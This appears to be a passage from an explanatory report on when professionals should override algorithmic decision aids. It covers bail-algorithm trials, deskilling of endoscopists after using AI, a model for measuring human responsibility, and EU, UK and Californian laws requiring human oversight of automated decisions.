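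| | Algorithm recommended release | Algorithm recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Only the cases where the judge and the algorithm disagreed affect the comparison. In 195 of them, only the algorithm favoured bail, so the defendant went free and later behaviour showed who was right. In the other 89, only the judge favoured bail, and who was right remains unknown. Assuming the algorithm was right in all 89 gives its best possible result relative to the judge, and assuming it was wrong in all of them gives its worst. These two results differ by about 19 percentage points of accuracy, a range the researchers narrowed by also using the cases where the judge saw the recommendation.

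The algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judges did. Its overall error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher than theirs. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was too harsh as well.

This finding is compatible with those of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies tested different algorithms in different ways. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so they tested whether the judge or the algorithm ranked defendants by risk more accurately. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as they were. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working alone required it in 25%. Part of the algorithm's poor performance may therefore come from its strict threshold, which officials could change.

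The result also depends on how bad one error is considered relative to the other. For missed court dates, judges alone were clearly better than the algorithm if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the trial results were inconclusive.

The method also requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell a defendant about it in a way that changes their behaviour. Nor can judges carry lessons from cases with a recommendation into cases without one. If they do, the algorithm also influences the "judge alone" decisions, and the comparison will tend to miss some of the algorithm's effect.

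### When the prediction is not the goal

An override can look like a mistake because the researcher measures only one of the professional's goals. Suppose a manager ignores a hiring test and picks people who stay 90 days instead of 100 but do 15% more work each day. They do as much work as the test's picks would do in 103.5 days, so the firm may gain from the overrides even though they shorten the average stay.

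Hoffman and colleagues checked this at six of their firms, where they had hourly output for about a quarter of all hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people. The data are compatible with a gain in hourly output of at most about 1% for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate, which is too little to make up for stays that were 6% shorter.

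Bail decisions are unusually suitable for this research because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also tested whether judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, and got similar results for missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime. In sentencing, a judge may also weigh punishment and rehabilitation, so a judge who overrides an algorithm may agree with its prediction of reoffending and still think a different sentence is right.

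Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County have to decide whether someone should visit a family now, but their software predicts whether the county will later remove the child from home. A report of a fresh injury may require a visit even if the predicted risk of removal is low.

The choice of outcome can also favour whoever is more lenient. In Dane County, about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If violent crime is the only outcome measured, most decisions to require bail will count as errors. This favours the judges, who required bail less often than the algorithm recommended it. But the algorithm's recommendation also took account of missed court dates and other crimes, which were much more common.

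Even the definition of a correct decision is open to dispute. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as correct if the defendant would have committed misconduct if released without it. Some defendants would miss court even after paying bail, so requiring it of them achieves nothing but still counts as correct. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and explain that judging a decision by what it prevents would require stronger assumptions.

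### What an organisation would have to record

Most organisations could calculate their override rate tomorrow, but it would not tell them whether overrides help. For that, they need to keep records of every case, including those where the person agreed with the algorithm:

- The recommendation exactly as the person saw it, with the score, the inputs and the software version. Without the inputs, nobody could have recalculated the faulty child-welfare scores.
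- The final decision, who made it, when, and how the case came to that person. If some staff get harder cases, their overrides will look worse than they are.
- The reason for each override and any information that the software lacked, written down before the outcome is known.
- The options that were really available. A hiring manager should record job offers that applicants refused, so that a forced second choice does not count as an override.
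- What happened afterwards, over the same period for every case and on every goal that matters, including the staff time spent.

Records alone still don't show how the decisions that nobody took would have turned out. To measure the effect of advice, the organisation can withhold it in a random share of cases, as in Dane County. To measure the effect of overrides, it can let staff enter them as usual but carry out the algorithm's recommendation anyway in a small random share of the overridden cases. Staff chose to override in these cases and in the rest, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the overrides.

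Suppose a retailer's staff try to override 1,000 stock recommendations a month, and the system randomly blocks 100 of them. If about half of all decisions turn out well, the estimated effect of overriding will have a margin of error of about ten percentage points after one month and three points after a year. Small benefits therefore take a long time to detect, and comparing individual employees takes longer still. Comparing broad groups of overrides, such as those for new and old products, is more practical.

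Ignoring a doctor's or judge's objections at random to test whether overrides help would usually be unacceptable. Courts and hospitals can instead assign similar cases to staff at random and compare the results, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. They can also learn from overrides that lead to the less restrictive option, because a court can observe how a defendant behaves after release but not how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

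## Skill, responsibility and legal limits on automatic decisions

An organisation with complete records of its overrides could still choose badly between automatic decisions and advice, because such records compare decisions one at a time and mostly while the aid is working. They leave out how people's skills change over the years, who is responsible for a mistake, what the law allows and which decisions people want to make themselves.

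### Losing skill by watching a machine

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes people worse at taking over when it fails. Her main examples came from industrial plants. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots the new level and swings back and forth around it. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

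Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect the event, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", six years before Lehner and colleagues asked how a weaker solver could judge a stronger one.

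Advisory use has the same problem. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She also described a 1980 study in which computer help made results worse because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

Her remedies were to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to train them on simulators. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, they should not build the plant.

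Later experiments partly support her. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better results in routine work (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse results when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The second correlation was much stronger, at −0.90, where the increase in automation was from analysing information to choosing an action, but that figure comes from only two experiments, both by the same research group.

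An aid that recommends an action is already past that line, even if a person must approve the recommendation. The result therefore favours giving people information over both advising and automating. Jamieson and Skraaning think the 18 experiments were reasonably selected, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. Most of the participants were students.

The importance of lost skill depends on how often people need it. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases, a person with its advice is right in 86%, and the aid is unavailable in 10 of every 1,000 cases. Suppose also that automatic use lowers the person's unaided accuracy from 80% to 60%, while advisory use preserves it. Compared with advising, automating then produces about 40 more right decisions in the 990 ordinary cases and 2 fewer in the other 10. Advising is better only if a decision during a breakdown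 matters at least about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. That could be true in an aircraft, but a clinic can often wait a day if its renewal software crashes.

### Endoscopists who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021, they introduced an AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. The doctor still carries out the examination and decides what to remove, so the AI only advises.

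Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The centres were taking part in a trial that randomly assigned examinations, by date, to go ahead with or without the AI, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

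The two groups of patients may have differed in ways that explain the fall. Zhou notes that the study does not make clear whether the later patients were assigned at random to examination without AI. The study also did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Women are less likely to have adenomas, and they made up 55% of the later patients compared with 62% of the earlier ones, so this difference should have raised the detection rate slightly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI.

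A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
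| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced group's improvement with the AI was statistically significant. That group had about a year and a half of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced group, the trial doesn't rule out a fall of up to about five points, slightly less than the six-point fall in Poland. The experienced group also gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it much.

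Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, a hospital that planned to withdraw its AI could expect its endoscopists to recover their skill, but they might still perform worse just after an unexpected AI failure.

Concern about skill is therefore a reason to give people regular practice without the aid, whether it advises or decides the rest of the time, and not a reason to prefer advising. If a person is right in 80% of cases and an aid in 90%, leaving one case in 20 to the person means about 5 fewer right decisions per 1,000 cases than letting the aid decide them all. Regular practice may still not be enough to preserve skill, because the Polish endoscopists kept doing some examinations without AI and their detection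 rate fell anyway.

### How much the person contributes

The person who approves a machine's decisions usually gets the blame when one goes wrong. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, offers a way to measure how much that person influenced the outcome:

human share = *H*(decision, given the aid's output) / *H*(decision)

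*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains about the final decision once the aid's output is known. If the person always follows the aid, nothing remains uncertain and their share is zero. If their decisions have no connection with the aid's output, their share is 100%. For an aid that recommends "yes" and "no" equally often, the formula gives:

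| How often the person follows the aid | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The table does not apply directly to Utah's early results, because the software there recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and 69% of the refusals. If their judgement had settled every request, knowing the software's output would have left 0.56 of the 0.82 bits of uncertainty about the decision, making the physicians' share a little over two thirds. They were therefore doing much more than formally approving the software's output.

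Douer and Meyer then calculated the human share for people who use an aid perfectly. It falls below 20% when the aid's *d*′ is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero at three times, even if the person has the formal power to overrule the aid. The exception is a person who values the outcomes very differently from the aid's designers. Their share can reach 40% to 50% even when the aid's *d*′ is three times theirs, because they have good reason to depart from advice that serves other goals. The model leaves out time, so it gives the same result whether the machine waits for approval or allows a limited time for a veto.

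*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments. The predicted shares correlated strongly with people's actual influence and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. These people relied on the aid too little, so they contributed more than they should have.

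As that result suggests, a large human share is not necessarily good. A person who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 100%. The measure is also an average over many cases, so a rare but vital veto barely raises it. Someone who follows an aid 999 times in 1,000 and prevents a disaster by overriding it once has a share of about 1%. The measure is most useful for identifying approvers who have almost no influence. A separate count of errors corrected and introduced is needed to tell whether a person's influence improves decisions.

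An approver with no influence over the decision may serve mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person protects the system and the company that built it. Douer and Meyer warn that such people face unjustified legal liability and may blame themselves for harm they could hardly have prevented.

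This is a reason to blame people in proportion to their influence over a decision, but it does not by itself favour either automating or advising. A hospital can give the approving doctor time, authority and information that the software lacks. If it won't, it would be fairer for the hospital to automate the decision openly and accept the liability itself.

### Rules that require human oversight

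Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human oversight as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state bills.

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules on human oversight of government algorithms often do harm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm. For example, a welfare office might defend a bad risk score by pointing out that a caseworker signs every decision.

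The experiments and field studies described earlier support the first claim in many settings, but skilled endoscopists corrected far more errors than they introduced, and child-welfare screeners partly resisted faulty scores. The evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that oversight works, nor does it show that oversight always fails. In the published version of the paper, Green (2022) proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This would stop an agency from choosing advisory use merely because it looks safer, without favouring either advising or automating in advance.

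Defenders of human involvement reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including giving reasons, protecting dignity, slowing a process down and providing someone to hold accountable. They argue that lawmakers should say which purpose they intend, because a person suited to one may be useless for another. For example, a caseworker who can explain a refusal kindly may be unable to spot a faulty score.

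Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a right to contest AI decisions in 2021. People can review disputed decisions afterwards, so such a right does not require them to approve every case. An appeal also brings in information that the software may lack. For example, the professor with the broken leg knows about the injury and has a strong reason to report it.

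Appeals correct only the errors that people notice and have the energy to contest. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims, wrongly refusing 600 and wrongly granting 400. Few people will appeal against money they should not have received. If a fifth of the people wrongly refused appeal, and reviewers correct four in five of those cases, their appeals will fix 96 of the 1,000 errors. Appeals also come too late to undo surgery or a month spent in jail. Relying on appeals therefore allows software to decide when a decision is easy to reverse, but favours having a person decide beforehand when it is not.

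If a decision must come with reasons, a caseworker who only approves a score can give them only if the software supplies them, and the software could then give them directly to the claimant. A caseworker adds something when they have considered the claimant's own account and can explain why it did or did not change the result.

The objection that is hardest to answer with figures is about who has the standing to judge. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A machine, unlike a human judge, could never be a defendant. If they are right, a court could have a good reason to keep a human judge who is less accurate than a machine. The argument is strongest for criminal punishment, which expresses a community's condemnation, and much weaker for detecting card fraud. It supports only a judge who really decides,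 not one who approves whatever the software recommends. Anyone who accepts the argument should still say how many extra wrong decisions they would tolerate, since defendants will suffer the consequences.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

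Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the protections against "solely" automated decisions simply by setting up a department of human reviewers, but courts have made that harder. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates a credit score for a lender, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review had been little more than symbolic when the company closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud.

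These judges asked how much a person had influenced the outcome, much as Douer and Meyer do. This approach might lead a lender to encourage staff to override more often, just to show that they are involved. Suppose a yes-or-no aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and staff cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Raising their overrides from 20 to 100 would cut correct decisions from 884 to 820. A better test is whether reviewers have the time, information and authority to change a decision, and whether their changes improve the results.

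Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each case. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

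Article 14 is not yet in force for these systems. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to publish detailed requirements.

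Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed more automatic decisions by replacing the British version of Article 22. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps is still solely automated.

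Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make those decisions after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The ban does not mention approvals, so it protects patients from wrongful refusals but does little about unnecessary treatment.

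| Law | When an aid may decide alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law, Article 22 | With a contractual need, a legal basis or explicit consent | Reconsider the decision if the affected person asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | The article does not prohibit it | Understand the system and be able to override or stop it |
| UK act of 2025 | For most decisions not based on sensitive data | Reconsider the decision if the affected person asks |
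| California's health insurance law | Not for refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Decide from the patient's own circumstances |

A legal duty to involve a person achieves little if that person spends almost no time on each decision. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor working at that speed could satisfy a rule that required only a signature, but not California's requirement to consider the patient's circumstances. Green wants governments to demand evidence that human reviewers improve decisions, but none of these four laws requires it.

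### Decisions people want to keep

People may want to make a decision themselves even if a machine would make it better. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine tasks, each from a different area of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

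| Area | Average answer | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10% |

For mental health, 32% wanted the AI to do nothing. Across all nine areas, people trusted a human working with AI about as much as a human alone, and they trusted both more than AI alone. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest link with wanting more automation. People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

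Respondents' preference for working with the AI is better supported than a preference for having the final say. Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does the work and leaves the final commitment to the person, as common. One respondent, for example, was happy for the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 9% of the written answers explicitly asked for approval, a veto or a similar form of control. Two thirds asked for help or collaboration, and nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result, with some asking for both.

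Most respondents (62%) viewed AI positively, so the wider public may want to keep more control. Workers may too. The paper cites an audit of 844 occupational tasks, and for nearly half of them workers wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

The survey asked people about delegating their own tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether they would want software to decide if they get bail or a loan. Someone who would rather work through their own grief, or choose a worse holiday by themselves, bears the consequences, which is a good reason to leave the choice to them. When a doctor or judge wants to keep control of a decision, the patient or defendant bears the consequences, so the professional's preference is a much weaker reason to accept worse results.
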